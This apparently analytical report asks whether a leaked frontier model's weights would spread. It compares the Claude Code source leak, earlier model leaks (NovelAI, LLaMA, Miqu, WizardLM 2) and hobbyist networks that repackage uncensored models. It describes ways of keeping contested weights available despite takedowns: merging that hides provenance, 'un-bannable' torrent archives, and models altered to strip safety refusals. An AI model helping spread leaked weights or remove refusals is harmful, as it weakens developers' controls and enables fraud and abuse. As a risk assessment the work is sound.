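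Later ports show how large the audience was. In October 2026 an unofficial version of *Grand Theft Auto V* that ran in a web browser went viral and disappeared within hours. Reports that its makers had used the leaked source are unconfirmed. Van der Sar reported in *Take-Two Targets Hundreds of GTA V Mobile Ports on GitHub*, for the news site TorrentFreak, that within days other developers had turned the browser version into apps for phones and Macs and put them on GitHub, the largest website for sharing code. In mid-November Take-Two sent GitHub takedown notices against the main projects. By Take-Two's count, one had 349 forks and another 263. A fork is a linked copy of a project under another user's account, and making one takes a single click.

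Most of these projects left out the game's own data to reduce their legal risk. One developer told users, "Because I care about me not getting sued, you will need your own copy." Users needed a copy of the browser version's data, so owning a legitimate disc did not help. Another project, however, offered the full 21.2 GB game for download, according to Take-Two.

Some projects also used GitHub's automated build service to turn files supplied by the user into a finished app, so a person who had never compiled anything could get a working game with a few clicks. One port that Take-Two did not target was still online on 19 November, but its developer had removed this feature. Anyone who wanted that version then had to compile it themselves, which excluded most players.

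The clearest sign of demand from people who just wanted to play was the response to Leonida, a GitHub project that aimed to run *Grand Theft Auto VI* on PCs. The game went on sale on 19 November 2026, only for consoles. Somebody distributed stolen files from an Xbox build on 20 November, and Leonida appeared the next day. GitHub disabled it three days later along with all its forks, 3,007 repositories (project folders with their file histories) in total, according to Output Lag's *GTA 6’s unofficial PC port lasted three days* (2026). Few of the people who forked Leonida can have contributed much to the unfinished port in three days, so most were probably following it or hoping to save a copy.

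Thousands of forks may offer little protection against a takedown, because GitHub can disable the whole network of forks at once. One user who has downloaded the files to a home computer does more to keep the code available than a thousand who only forked it, but GitHub's counters don't show who has a local copy.

### The Claude Code leak

Claude Code is a program that runs on a developer's computer and sends requests to Anthropic's models, which write and edit code. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic published version 2.1.88 on npm, a public library of JavaScript software. The package included a source map, a file that programmers use to trace errors in compressed code back to the original text. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that anyone could use the map to reconstruct Claude Code's full source code. The 59.8 MB file contained about 512,000 lines, according to gentic.news.

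Every user who had installed that version of Claude Code already had the source, so no thief had an exclusive copy to sell. A security researcher, Chaofan Shou, noticed the file within hours, and copies spread across GitHub the same day. The wshoffner.dev blog post *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It* reports that people also archived the code on decentralised services that don't respond to takedown notices.

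Anthropic sent GitHub a notice that evening. Ars Technica reported that it named one repository with the leaked code and nearly a hundred forks. GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories, explaining in a published note that Anthropic had alleged that all or most of the forks infringed to the same extent as the original.

GitHub doesn't normally remove a whole network of forks because of one complaint. *A Better DMCA Process* announced that copyright owners would have to investigate and report each fork separately, because forks can differ a great deal from the original project. PiunikaWeb reported that GitHub treated the Claude Code network as a whole because it had more than 100 repositories and Anthropic alleged that most of them infringed its copyright. GitHub had also disabled an entire network after an Anthropic notice in March 2025, but that network had only 15 repositories, and GitHub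 (2025) recorded that Anthropic had identified all the known forks.

This time most of the disabled repositories were legitimate. Thousands of developers had forked Anthropic's official public repository for Claude Code, which doesn't contain the leaked source. TechCrunch's *Anthropic took down thousands of GitHub repos* (2026) reported that the company called the removal of these forks an accident. Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks* reported that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said it was "not intentional" and that his colleague Thariq Shihipar blamed a communication mistake. Anthropic withdrew its notices for everything except one repository and 96 forks.

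After checking, Anthropic still wanted only 97 of the 8,100 disabled repositories removed, or about 1%. The others are not evidence of demand for the leaked code, because many were forks of a project that Anthropic had published on purpose. The 97 are not a full count of the copies either, since they leave out those in unrelated repositories, on other websites and on people's own disks.

Outlets also reported much larger numbers. The blog post on wshoffner.dev put the number of forks at more than 41,500 by the time Anthropic withdrew the package. That is five times the size of the network GitHub disabled, so either the number is wrong or it includes forks of other repositories, perhaps even of programs inspired by the leak. Stars are even weaker evidence, because a GitHub star is only a bookmark, and people often star projects in the news without opening them. Some supposed copies were malware.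 GitHub's note and Anthropic's statements are better sources than these totals, although they measure what the company tried to remove rather than how many people had the code.

### The rewrite

Sigrid Jin, a Korean programmer whom the Wall Street Journal had profiled as the world's heaviest user of Claude Code, got up at four in the morning after the leak and rebuilt the tool's core architecture as claw-code, according to wshoffner.dev. People could use claw-code to study or extend the design without hosting Anthropic's files, and the notices that Anthropic left in force concerned copies of the files themselves.

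The legality of claw-code is unsettled. Copyright protects the way a programmer expresses an idea in code, but others may write a different program that does the same job. Developers who want to avoid infringement use a clean-room process, in which one team studies the original and writes a description, and a second team that has never seen the original works from the description. A rewrite made overnight by someone with access to the leaked source doesn't have that protection. If claw-code closely follows the original's structure, a court could treat it as an unauthorised adaptation, even if an AI tool wrote it in another programming language.

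American law grants copyright only to works with a human author, and Anthropic's engineers rely heavily on Claude to write their code. The blog post on wshoffner.dev raised the possibility that the company does not own all of Claude Code for this reason. The argument probably does not hold for the whole program, since people can hold copyright in what they wrote, selected and arranged themselves. But it could make it harder for Anthropic to show in court that Jin had copied a protected part.

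Trade secret law might not help much either. The California Court of Appeal refused to protect DeCSS as a secret because it had already spread widely online. The owner of the leaked code here had put it on a public website.

### What the code leak can tell us about weights

The leaked Claude Code files contained no model weights, so anyone who compiled the program still had to pay Anthropic for access to its models or connect it to a different model. The leak gave most developers a chance to see how a successful AI product worked, and perhaps to borrow ideas for their own.

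The Claude Code leak is still useful evidence about the first day of a leak. Many AI developers watch Anthropic's releases closely, and some copied the files and published them under their own accounts within hours. At least one had the skill and enthusiasm to start building immediately. Model weights posted publicly by mistake would probably attract the same people just as quickly.

The Claude Code source map was small enough for GitHub to accept as an ordinary file, and any laptop could open it. If each of the 8,100 disabled repositories had contained its own copy, the copies would have totaled about 484 GB, less than half the size of one trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter. Most of the developers who copied it probably could not easily mirror or run such a model.

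Builders also couldn't rewrite a leaked model. Jin could read Claude Code's source, understand the design and write something similar in different words, but nobody can read a trillion numbers and write a new set that does the same thing. Builders who wanted the model's abilities would have to use the leaked weights, and would risk legal action from the developer for as long as they did so publicly.

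However, a leaked model's weights would be worth much more to people who could run them. Having Claude Code's source didn't save anyone the price of a subscription, while a frontier model's weights would replace the part of the service that customers pay for. The modest number of confirmed copies on GitHub could therefore understate how many people would want to use a leaked model, even though far fewer could host one.

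How soon the public got the weights would also depend on how they leaked. If the developer published them by accident, thousands of people might start downloading before it noticed. A thief, like the first people to hold the *Grand Theft Auto V* code, would have something to sell and a reason to keep quiet, so the public might not see the files for a year or more.

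## What happened after earlier AI models leaked?

Companies lost control of four AI models between October 2022 and April 2024: an image generator from NovelAI, Meta's LLaMA, a Mistral model known as Miqu, and Microsoft's WizardLM 2. Volunteers copied and adapted all four, and no owner got every copy offline. But enthusiasts could run these models on machines they owned or could rent cheaply, and for at least three of the four, a better model that anyone could legally download came out within months.

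### NovelAI's image model

Anlatan, an American company, runs NovelAI, a subscription service for writing stories and making pictures with AI. The service added its image generator on 3 October 2022, according to the encyclopedia entry *NovelAI*. Three days later, somebody broke into the company's systems, and a torrent of its models and source code soon circulated on 4chan.

The generator was a version of Stable Diffusion, a free model that had come out that August. Anlatan had trained it further on pictures from Danbooru, a large archive of anime art. Stable Diffusion has about a billion parameters, so a checkpoint, or saved copy of the weights, was about 4 GB, and a gaming PC could run it. Hobbyists already had Stable Diffusion and Waifu Diffusion, a version volunteers had trained on anime. Many thought NovelAI's version produced better images, and the leak let them use it without paying.

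Some of the people who spread the files were helping others with weaker computers. On 12 November Anlatan sent Google two complaints about notebooks that distributed the leaked checkpoint on Colab, a service that runs users' code on Google's machines, according to text a user later pasted into the discussion thread *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*. Anlatan (2022) also sent GitHub a notice on 30 November about a project that advertised a version for low video memory, along with 23 forks. It said that the project linked to the leaked software and included some of the company's server code, and that it had caught the same user once before.

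The leaked model spread furthest through merging, in which a hobbyist averages the weights of two models, number by number. If *A* and *B* are the values of the same parameter in the two models, the merged value is

*wA* + (1 − *w*)*B*,

where *w* is the share the hobbyist wants from the first model. Averaging two unrelated models produces nonsense. But NovelAI's model and most of the hobbyists' models had started from Stable Diffusion, so their parameters still corresponded. Merging takes minutes on a home computer and needs no training pictures, and the result is no larger than either parent.

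Merging also hides where the weights came from. A merged file has a different checksum from the leaked one and may not contain any record of the models it was made from. Suppose somebody merges equal parts of the leaked model and a legal one, and four other people in turn merge the result equally with another legal model. The leaked model's share falls to 1/32, or about 3%. It is not obvious at which step the model stops being a copy of the leak.

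The best-known merge in this dispute was Anything V3, which makes anime pictures. In *ACertainThing*, JosephusCheung understood it to be several models merged "in just the right way" and attributed its popularity to the good pictures it made from poor prompts. Its users may not have known or cared whether it contained anything from NovelAI.

One user pasted Anlatan's complaints into the thread about Anything V3 as proof that the model infringed copyright, and warned of a $500,000 fine. The complaints concerned notebooks that distributed the original checkpoint, so they did not show what was in Anything V3. Others called the post spam and pointed out that Anlatan had not sent the model's host any such notice. Somebody asked whether NovelAI had itself taken artists' work. A similar accusation against a later model in the series and another popular merge appeared on xyn-ai's *anything-v4.0*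 page.

Even cooperative makers could not always say what had gone into their models. One user, who wanted to keep the leak out of their own training, asked the maker of an anime model whether it contained NovelAI's weights. The maker answered that the model was not based on the leak but might have picked it up through a merge, and could not remember which models had been merged. The maker said the next version would use only Waifu Diffusion or other models outside the "leaked" category, but that remaking the current one would cost too much. Another hobbyist offered a model built on a version of Anything V3 "that had most of the NAI removed from it", listed two of the other ingredients as question marks, and apologised for not keeping track.

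These makers had practical reasons to avoid the leak, since anyone who built on a model with a doubtful history risked a complaint later, especially if they wanted to make money from it. JosephusCheung disliked merging for a different reason. They considered it unscientific and a waste of time, and trained a replacement for Anything V3 from their own model. People evidently asked about the replacement's origins too, because its page has the heading "Is it a NovelAI based model?"

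Anlatan's notices did not stop the merges. In July 2026, Anything V3 was still on Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models, as Linaqruf's *anything-v3.0*. *Anything V5 (MNN)*, a 1.23 GB phone version of a later model in the series, came out in 2026. Its publisher described its source only as a "popular anime-style" checkpoint on another sharing site, so users cannot tell from that description whether it still contains any of NovelAI's weights.

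The company did better by improving its product. In November 2023 it released a subscriber-only generator that used a newer version of Stable Diffusion and made larger pictures. *NovelAI Diffusion V3*, a guide by one of its users, has a section on why the new model was so much better than the ones people could run at home.

### LLaMA

LLaMA was a more important leak because it gave the public a language model close to the best of its day. Meta announced it on 24 February 2023 in four sizes (7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters) and offered the weights to researchers who applied and accepted a noncommercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a torrent of all four models on 4chan. At two bytes per parameter, the four models take up about 236 GB.

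*Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that in Meta's tests LLaMA beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on all twenty tasks and the largest language models from DeepMind and Google on nearly all of them. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* called LLaMA the most powerful model of its kind yet released to the public. Free language models already existed, including the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, but BLOOM was weaker than LLaMA and much harder to run.

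Enthusiasts soon ran LLaMA on modest hardware. gHacks' *Brace for impact* reported that one downloader loaded the smallest model in about 22 GB of graphics memory, which a top gaming card could provide. The programmer Simon Willison ran the 13-billion-parameter version on a laptop with 64 GB of memory. Another user fitted the largest on a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip that people could rent for about $2 an hour.

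The best account of how the files spread comes from Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts as shawwn. He started downloading the torrent and found that it would take more than 16 hours, or at most about 4 MB per second. In the part he already had, he found that the leaker had accidentally included their personal download link from Meta. The link still worked, so he used it to download the models from Meta's own servers at 220 MB per second, and he was trying LLaMA out within about half an hour.

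He publicized the link, and Meta shut it off within two hours. Presser then set out to host the files himself. He knew from an earlier project that this could be expensive, since hosting companies usually charge for every gigabyte they send. At nine cents a gigabyte, a common list price, a thousand downloads of the full set would have cost about $21,000. But Cloudflare's storage service had no such charge, and Presser had a mirror running there in about ninety minutes. His announcement got more than 140,000 views, and he assumed that thousands of people had downloaded the models, though he had no count.

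Presser wanted an assistant on his own computer that could read his email and make his phone calls. He also enjoyed the challenge and found the response "very gratifying". None of these motives depended on keeping LLaMA to himself. He thought the benefits of such models would far outweigh the harm.

Presser also helped make LLaMA usable. Early users had complained on Twitter that its answers were terrible. He traced the problem to the settings in Meta's sample code, which among other things did nothing to stop the model from repeating itself. He published better settings and judged the results close to GPT-3's. A leaked model can look much worse than it is until someone with experience sets it up.

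Much of the work that followed the LLaMA leak did not need it. Stanford researchers trained Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that followed instructions, and withheld its weights while they talked to Meta. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer who used 4chan, turned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model into a chatbot that users prompted to write hate speech, but he said he had downloaded it legitimately.

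Other projects used no weights of Meta's but became more useful because so many people had them. The programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, free software that runs LLaMA on ordinary computers. The researchers behind the chatbot Vicuna, another version of LLaMA, avoided publishing Meta's weights by releasing only the differences between their model and the original. A user who already had LLaMA could add the two together:

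original weights + published differences = new model.

This respected Meta's licence, but it gave anyone without Meta's approval who wanted to try Vicuna a new reason to find a leaked copy. It is therefore hard to say how much of LLaMA's success with hobbyists came from the leak. Approved researchers supplied several of the ideas, and the leak let many more people try them.

Meta did not deny the leak, and told Vice that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" (*Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*). It also began asking websites to remove copies. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, warned users not to upload the weights. On 20 March, a contractor acting for Meta sent GitHub a notice about Presser's project (Meta, 2023), and GitHub disabled a network of 403 repositories. GitHub used the procedure for large networks that it later applied to Claude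 Code. Presser's project was only a script for downloading LLaMA, so its forks did not have to store the 236 GB of weights.

After the notices, Meta said it would continue its open research, according to Fortune (2023). In June two senators wrote to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA. Their letter listed spam, fraud, malware and harassment among the dangers (US Senate, 2023). The next day Siegel (2023), in *‘RedPilled AI’*, warned that 4chan users could use such models to radicalise people. In July, less than five months after the leak, Meta released Llama 2 with a licence that allowed most businesses to use it, which left few people with any reason to look for the original.

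### Miqu

On about 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev posted an unfamiliar language model with 70 billion parameters on Hugging Face, and somebody linked to it on 4chan the same day. The model used the same prompt format as Mistral's models, and people guessed that "Miqu" stood for "Mistral quantised". Quantising a model means storing each parameter with fewer bits. At five bits each, 70 billion parameters take up about 44 GB, so an enthusiast with two high-end gaming cards could run Miqu at a reasonable speed.

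The leaked Mistral model was remarkably good for its size. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, it matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best free model, on most tasks in users' first tests, and came second only to OpenAI's GPT-4 on one test. These were quick comparisons by excited users, but they explain why people wanted the files even though Mixtral was free and legal.

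Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, soon confirmed the leak and blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access, VentureBeat reported. Mistral had made the model, an old one, by further training Meta's Llama 2. The leaked copy carried a watermark, which can help a company work out whose copy got out but doesn't stop anyone from using the model. Mensch left a comment on Miqu's Hugging Face page suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", but he did not ask Hugging Face to take the model down.

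One user did ask for Miqu to be removed, in a thread called *Ethical issue(s)*, out of respect for Mistral and for fear that leaks would discourage companies from sharing models. Most of the replies were hostile. People said they were seeding the model, would upload it again, or would put it on another peer-to-peer network. One argued that Llama 2 would never have existed without the LLaMA leak, and another described keeping Miqu online as a "digital middle finger" to companies that lock their models away. Similar defiance had kept DeCSS on the web, but these things were easy to say, and Mistral never tested whether people meant them.

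The leaker had posted only quantised files, so somebody converted them back into the larger format that tools for altering models use. This could not restore the precision lost in quantising, but it made Miqu much easier to build on. In *miqu-1-103b-GGUF*, wolfram used that version to make a model with 103 billion parameters by stacking three overlapping sections of Miqu's layers, which gave it 120 layers instead of the original 80. Two other volunteers then published compressed versions of the result.

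Unlike many of the people who merged anime models, wolfram listed all the sources, including the leaked files. In a mock disclaimer, wolfram wrote that the model "contains leaked weights" and that nobody should use it, then argued that nobody can own the copyright in weights produced by a machine, and that models trained on everyone's writing should be free to everyone. Mensch's relaxed response probably made this openness easier, since a maker who expects a takedown notice has good reason to be vague about sources.

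Demand for Miqu didn't last. Meta released Llama 3, a stronger model of the same size, less than three months after the leak, and wolfram's page now directs readers to Mistral's "newer, better, official models". By August 2026, wolfram's compressed version had only 28 downloads a month, and another Miqu derivative on Hugging Face had 23. These counts leave out copies elsewhere, including other volunteers' versions, but they suggest that few people now want a model that once thrilled thousands of hobbyists, although anyone can still get it.

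### WizardLM 2

Microsoft researchers published WizardLM 2 on purpose in April 2024, then deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required check for "toxicity", or offensive and harmful output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had downloaded the model before it was deleted and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face.

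The researchers had published two versions of WizardLM 2. The smaller had 7 billion parameters and could run on a gaming PC. The larger had 141 billion, which took up about 282 GB at two bytes each, so most hobbyists would have needed a compressed copy and several graphics cards to run it. It was a retrained version of a model that Mistral had given away days earlier. Microsoft described WizardLM 2 as one of the most powerful open models. Meta released Llama 3 the same week.

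Downloading the larger version, at 282 GB, takes more than six hours at 100 megabits per second, so someone with an ordinary home connection could easily have missed the few hours when it was available. At a gigabit per second, the download takes about 38 minutes. The people who saved it probably had unusually fast connections or used rented servers, and a handful of them were enough to supply everyone else.

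The volunteers who redistributed WizardLM 2 also had a good legal argument. The researchers had released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to redistribute the material and does not let the publisher cancel that permission. Microsoft declined to comment to 404 Media. The case shows how quickly volunteers will preserve a model that is about to disappear, but it is weak evidence of how many would do so if they expected a lawsuit.

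### Since 2025

Nobody appears to have confirmed a public leak of a closed language model's weights in 2025 or 2026. The closest event in 2025 involved models that OpenAI was about to give away. At the start of August, users noticed several Hugging Face pages with names containing "gpt-oss", under accounts that included OpenAI staff, but the pages soon disappeared. TAO Daily's *Leak suggests OpenAI’s open-source AI model release is imminent* reported that a leaked configuration file revealed details of the design. OpenAI released the models on 5 August (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*). They came in two sizes under the Apache licence, and The Decoder noted that the larger could run on a single 80 GB chip. Anyone who had saved the files early had them only a few days before the public release.

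Anthropic had several embarrassments in 2026, but none exposed model weights. In March it accidentally revealed a draft blog post about Mythos, a new model with exceptional hacking abilities, according to Fortune (2026). The Claude Code leak followed days later. In April some users got into Mythos itself, reportedly by guessing where it was online. They had reached the model on Anthropic's servers, so the company could shut them out again, although the headline *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) calls this a leak.

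There has also been at least one alleged leak. In *numbat*, an anonymous account, burner22, offered what it described as an unfinished version of Anthropic's next large model, 7.72 TB in 772 parts, and said mirrors were welcome. People dispute whether it is genuine, and the evidence on the page is weak. The account pointed out that "numbat" appears as a codename in the Claude Code source, but anyone could have read that after March. It also argued that the files were consistent with one another, but a careful forger could have made them consistent.

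By 1 November 2026, the page had 5,846 downloads in a month and 68 likes. If each download had been a complete 7.72 TB copy, Hugging Face would have sent about 45 million gigabytes. That is very unlikely, particularly since the account was still asking people to wait while it uploaded the rest. Hugging Face can also count a download when someone fetches only a small file. The count still shows that thousands of people, or their automated programs, will look at an alleged frontier model from an unknown source, though far fewer can have had enough free space to keep it.

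### Would a frontier leak go the same way?

The four models were much smaller than a frontier model is likely to be.

| Model | Size | Time to send one copy at 100 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| NovelAI's image checkpoint | 4 GB | 5 minutes |
| Miqu, at five bits per parameter | 44 GB | 1 hour |
| LLaMA, all four versions | 236 GB | 5 hours |
| WizardLM 2, larger version | 282 GB | 6 hours |
| A trillion-parameter model, one byte each | 1 TB | 22 hours |
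| The files that burner22 described | 7.72 TB | 7 days |

Very large files are no longer unusual. *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) listed fifteen notable releases on Hugging Face between mid-June and mid-July, the largest with 952 billion parameters. But Hugging Face stores those models and pays for the bandwidth. It would probably remove a leaked frontier model as soon as the developer complained, and volunteers would then have to provide the storage and bandwidth themselves.

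Some volunteers are already preparing to do without it. *LibreAGI* (2026) describes a members-only BitTorrent site that preserves open-weight models and gives four times the usual credit to anyone who seeds the only remaining copy. Another site, llama.garden, lets users report that a model's torrent has no seeders, so that somebody who has the files can seed it again. Both sites are meant to prevent the loss of seeders that Kaune and colleagues measured. At the end of November 2026, however, LibreAGI's entire catalogue of 33 items was 936 GB, smaller than the trillion-parameter model in the table. The originals were also all still on Hugging Face, so nobody yet needed the archive to get them.

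A frontier model would also be harder to build on. NovelAI's weights spread through hundreds of merges because hobbyists had other models with the same origin, and Miqu was derived from Llama 2, which they already knew well. A closed developer's model would probably have its own design, with no freely available models similar enough to average it with. Hobbyists could still compress it, but training it further would take far more computing power than most of them have.

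People would have a much stronger reason to use a leaked frontier model like Mythos, though, because it can do things that no free model can. Each of the four earlier models was at best somewhat better than what anyone could get legally, and people still rushed to get them. The advantage would shrink as free models improved, as it did for LLaMA and Miqu, but for some months a leaked copy could be the only way to have those abilities without the developer's supervision.

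The developer would also have more to lose. Mensch could joke about Miqu because Mistral had moved on to better models. A company whose main product had leaked would be more likely to send takedown notices to every host it could find, as Anlatan and Meta did, and could afford to keep sending them.

The biggest difference may be who gets the files first. LLaMA and Miqu both seem to have leaked through people outside the company who had received the weights legitimately, and WizardLM 2 was public from the start. When a company keeps its weights on its own servers, fewer outsiders have them, so a leak is more likely to begin with a thief or an insider. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* argued that Mythos had sharply increased the incentive to steal Anthropic's weights. A thief might keep them private, as the first holders of the *Grand Theft Auto V* code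 did. We know about these four leaks only because somebody made the files public, so they are bound to make people who obtain models seem more willing to share them than they are.

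## Would local-model hobbyists copy and repackage a leaked frontier model?

Some hobbyists probably would. They already convert thousands of free models into forms that run on ordinary computers, and a handful of people could keep a leaked one available. But the models hobbyists like best are less than a hundredth the size of a trillion-parameter model, and the volunteers who do most of the converting depend on a website that would probably delete leaked files.

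### Who runs models at home

The closest count of these hobbyists comes from Ollama, whose free program downloads and runs an open-weight model with a single command. Ollama's *all aboard open models* (2026) reported that 8.9 million developers were using it that July. Open Source For You's *Ollama Secures $65M Series B For Local AI Developer Tools* (2026) reported that this was a monthly figure and had doubled since January. Ollama published the number while announcing new investment, so it had a reason to count generously. Many of its users run models for work, and some use the company's own servers. But other people use programs such as llama.cpp, so the number who run models on their own machines is probably in the millions.

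Hugging Face has an even larger community, though much of it consists of researchers and companies. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) put the community at more than 18 million people sharing over 3 million models.

Ollama says its users care most about ownership, cost and privacy. Free models already offer all of these, so a leaked frontier model would have to be more capable to attract people.

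Most hobbyists could not run a leaked frontier model. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 4 GB and can run on a recent laptop, while one with 30 billion takes up 15 GB and suits a good gaming card. Keener hobbyists buy machines such as Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer with 128 GB of memory. A trillion-parameter model with the same compression needs 500 GB for its weights and more for its working memory, so a hobbyist would have to link at least five of these machines. In 2026, it cost about $20,000 to buy enough of them to run a 700-billion-parameter model.

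Most of the models that hobbyists alter and share are small. The AI security company 10a Labs, in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), found that 41% of the altered models in its survey had between 3 and 8 billion parameters.

### What 10a Labs counted

Developers usually train open-weight models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud. An "uncensored" model is a version that somebody has altered to refuse less often. These models are a useful comparison for a leak because volunteers spread them without help from the original developers, some of whom would rather the altered versions did not exist. The main difference from a leak is that most of the developers' licences allow people to alter and share the weights, so the volunteers have had little to fear from the developers.

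10a Labs searched Hugging Face for uncensored models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It used keywords in English, Chinese and Japanese, and also checked everything that 15 prolific accounts had posted. It found 17,727 candidate repositories and used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort them. GPT-5 classified about 30% as irrelevant. The rest included 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed redistributions, 547 merges and 178 datasets.

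Nobody checked GPT-5's decisions against a human's, so its error rate is unknown. 10a Labs also counted repositories rather than distinct sets of weights, and two repositories can hold the same model. The totals are therefore approximate.

On average, other people had repackaged each original 2.4 times. A few popular producers raise that average. One account, huihui-ai, had published 192 originals, which others had turned into about 1,800 compressed versions, or more than nine per original. Without huihui-ai, the average falls to about 1.9.

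10a Labs found at least 1,055 producers, who alter models, and at least 1,011 redistributors, who compress them. Only 24% of the producers also redistributed, and 10a Labs saw no sign that the two groups coordinated. Redistributors copied models from producers' public pages, and some also accepted requests from users. Someone who leaked a model would therefore not need to know how to compress it, or know anyone who did, as long as the files stayed online long enough for a redistributor to find them.

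Most producers contribute only occasionally, and 61% published only one uncensored model. Redistribution is far more concentrated. Three accounts, mradermacher (2,905), Triangle104 (936) and RichardErkhov (364), made 52% of the compressed versions. The mradermacher account describes itself as a team, has automated much of the work and runs a public request page with about 3,000 discussions. RichardErkhov claims to belong to the same team, so about half of redistributions may come from only two groups.

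Some of the figures for individual accounts are inconsistent. 10a Labs says that uncensored models make up 6% of RichardErkhov's output, but the 364 uncensored models it counts are only about 1.4% of the more than 26,000 models it says the account has. The ranking of the largest accounts is probably more reliable than the percentages.

Hobbyists altered far more models once it became easy. In late 2025 a programmer released a tool that let people alter a model with one command. Hobbyists had been publishing about 89 original altered models a month, and over the next four and a half months they published about 338 a month.

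Ease of use also seems to have determined which models people built on. 10a Labs found 1,643 programs on GitHub that used or recommended an uncensored model. GPT-5 classified 25% of them as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, meaning they could serve harmless or harmful purposes. People created about 30 such programs a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The growth sped up in mid-2025, months before the one-command tool increased the supply of models. 10a Labs instead linked the growth to Ollama, which appeared in the instructions for 43% of the programs. Direct downloads from Hugging Face appeared in only 14%.

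That explanation is plausible, but it is based only on timing and on what developers wrote in their instructions. Free models were also improving in 2025, which could have encouraged people to build more programs regardless of the tools they used. Few of the programs had much of an audience, since together they had about 11,600 stars, an average of about seven each.

If 10a Labs is right about Ollama, a leaked model would lose most of its potential builders at the start. Ollama is an investor-backed company and would be unlikely to offer stolen weights in its catalogue. Builders would have to find, check and set up the files themselves, which few of the people behind those 1,643 programs had needed to do.

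### Many copies on a few accounts

Repackaging protects a model against the loss of any one copy. If a producer deletes an original, the compressed versions stay up under other people's names. Hugging Face removed Triangle104's profile and models after 10a Labs collected its data, and 10a Labs says copies of those models persist elsewhere but gives no count. Repackagers could also make new compressed versions from any originals that remained.

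However, most of the copies 10a Labs counted were on one website, which could remove thousands of them in a day by changing its policy. 10a Labs called redistribution the ecosystem's narrowest point, because action against a few accounts would affect much of the supply.

The largest repackagers are the people best able to repackage a leaked frontier model, but they also have the most to lose. An account like mradermacher's has thousands of legal models, a queue of requests and a reputation that took more than two years to build, and it could lose all of that by posting stolen weights. The first repackager would more likely be a newcomer with a fresh account, as Miqu Dev apparently was.

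It would take only one willing redistributor to repackage a leaked frontier model. If each of the 1,011 redistributors independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 64%. At one in two hundred it would be over 99%, and at one in ten thousand about 10%. Nobody knows which of these is closest. Repackaging would also be harder than usual, because compression tools and programs like llama.cpp support the designs of published models. If a closed model had an unfamiliar design and its code had not leaked with it, somebody would first have to work out how to run it.

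Some users have begun to worry about depending on Hugging Face. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of 2.2 billion downloads up to August 2025, describes the site as the main global platform for sharing open-weight models since 2019. In September 2026 Nvidia announced that it was buying the company. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that the site would remain "an open platform for the entire AI ecosystem", according to Axios. One user, NitrAI, wrote in *My (really ugly) thoughts on NVIDIA acquiring Hugging Face* that they were unsettled to see a neutral site pass to a company they regard as a hardware monopoly. Frontier developers are among Nvidia's biggest customers, so Nvidia would have a further reason to act quickly if one of them reported a leak.

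Users have already moved banned models in bulk from one host to another. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced a ban on models that imitate real people, after pressure from payment companies. People had used many of these models to make sexual images of real people without their consent. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users organised an effort to save the models and uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face. Neither the ban nor the harm the models did stopped these users. But such models are usually small add-ons to an image generator, often under a few hundred megabytes, and Hugging Face stored them for free.

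Some backups offer less protection than their makers may hope. A hobbyist runs a Hugging Face account called *backups*, which holds copies of 15 models, including one with 685 billion parameters. On its profile, the hobbyist asks the company not to delete the account, because Hugging Face's storage system shouldn't need any extra space for the copies. The copies would survive if the original developers withdrew their models, but not if Hugging Face removed them. They also cost the hobbyist almost nothing, unlike a terabyte of disk space at home.

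### The torrent archives

Several new sites aim to keep models available without a central host. Pirate Face, whose name and logo recall the film-sharing site The Pirate Bay, turns models on Hugging Face into torrents. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* calls the service "un-bannable" and lists more than 669,000 eligible models. It currently accepts only models that are already on Hugging Face under the permissive Apache 2.0 or MIT licence. It plans to let users publish directly, which could make it more useful to a leaker, depending on what it allows.

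Few people are seeding these models so far. In Pirate Face's live list of popular models, the eight with any seeders had between one and nine each. (The home page also shows 1,240 and 1,800 seeders, but in mock-up illustrations.) Two files under 1 GB had seven and nine seeders, while a 765 GB DeepSeek model had one. The list also shows 497,000 downloads for the DeepSeek model, apparently from Hugging Face. Even allowing for automated requests, far more people wanted that model than were seeding it.

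The shortage of seeders is unsurprising while Hugging Face supplies the same files quickly and for free. Pirate Face's torrents can even fetch their data from Hugging Face. More people might seed if the originals disappeared, but the list doesn't show how many would set aside 765 GB to do so.

LibreAGI, the members-only archive that rewards people for seeding rare models, has stricter rules. People join by invitation or application, and they earn more credit for seeding larger files and for seeding longer. The site counts each member as one copy, however many computers they use. According to *LibreAGI*, its catalogue had 33 entries on 30 November 2026, the largest of which was 84.5 GB. Of the 33, 23 were uncensored models and 30 belonged to the Qwen family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

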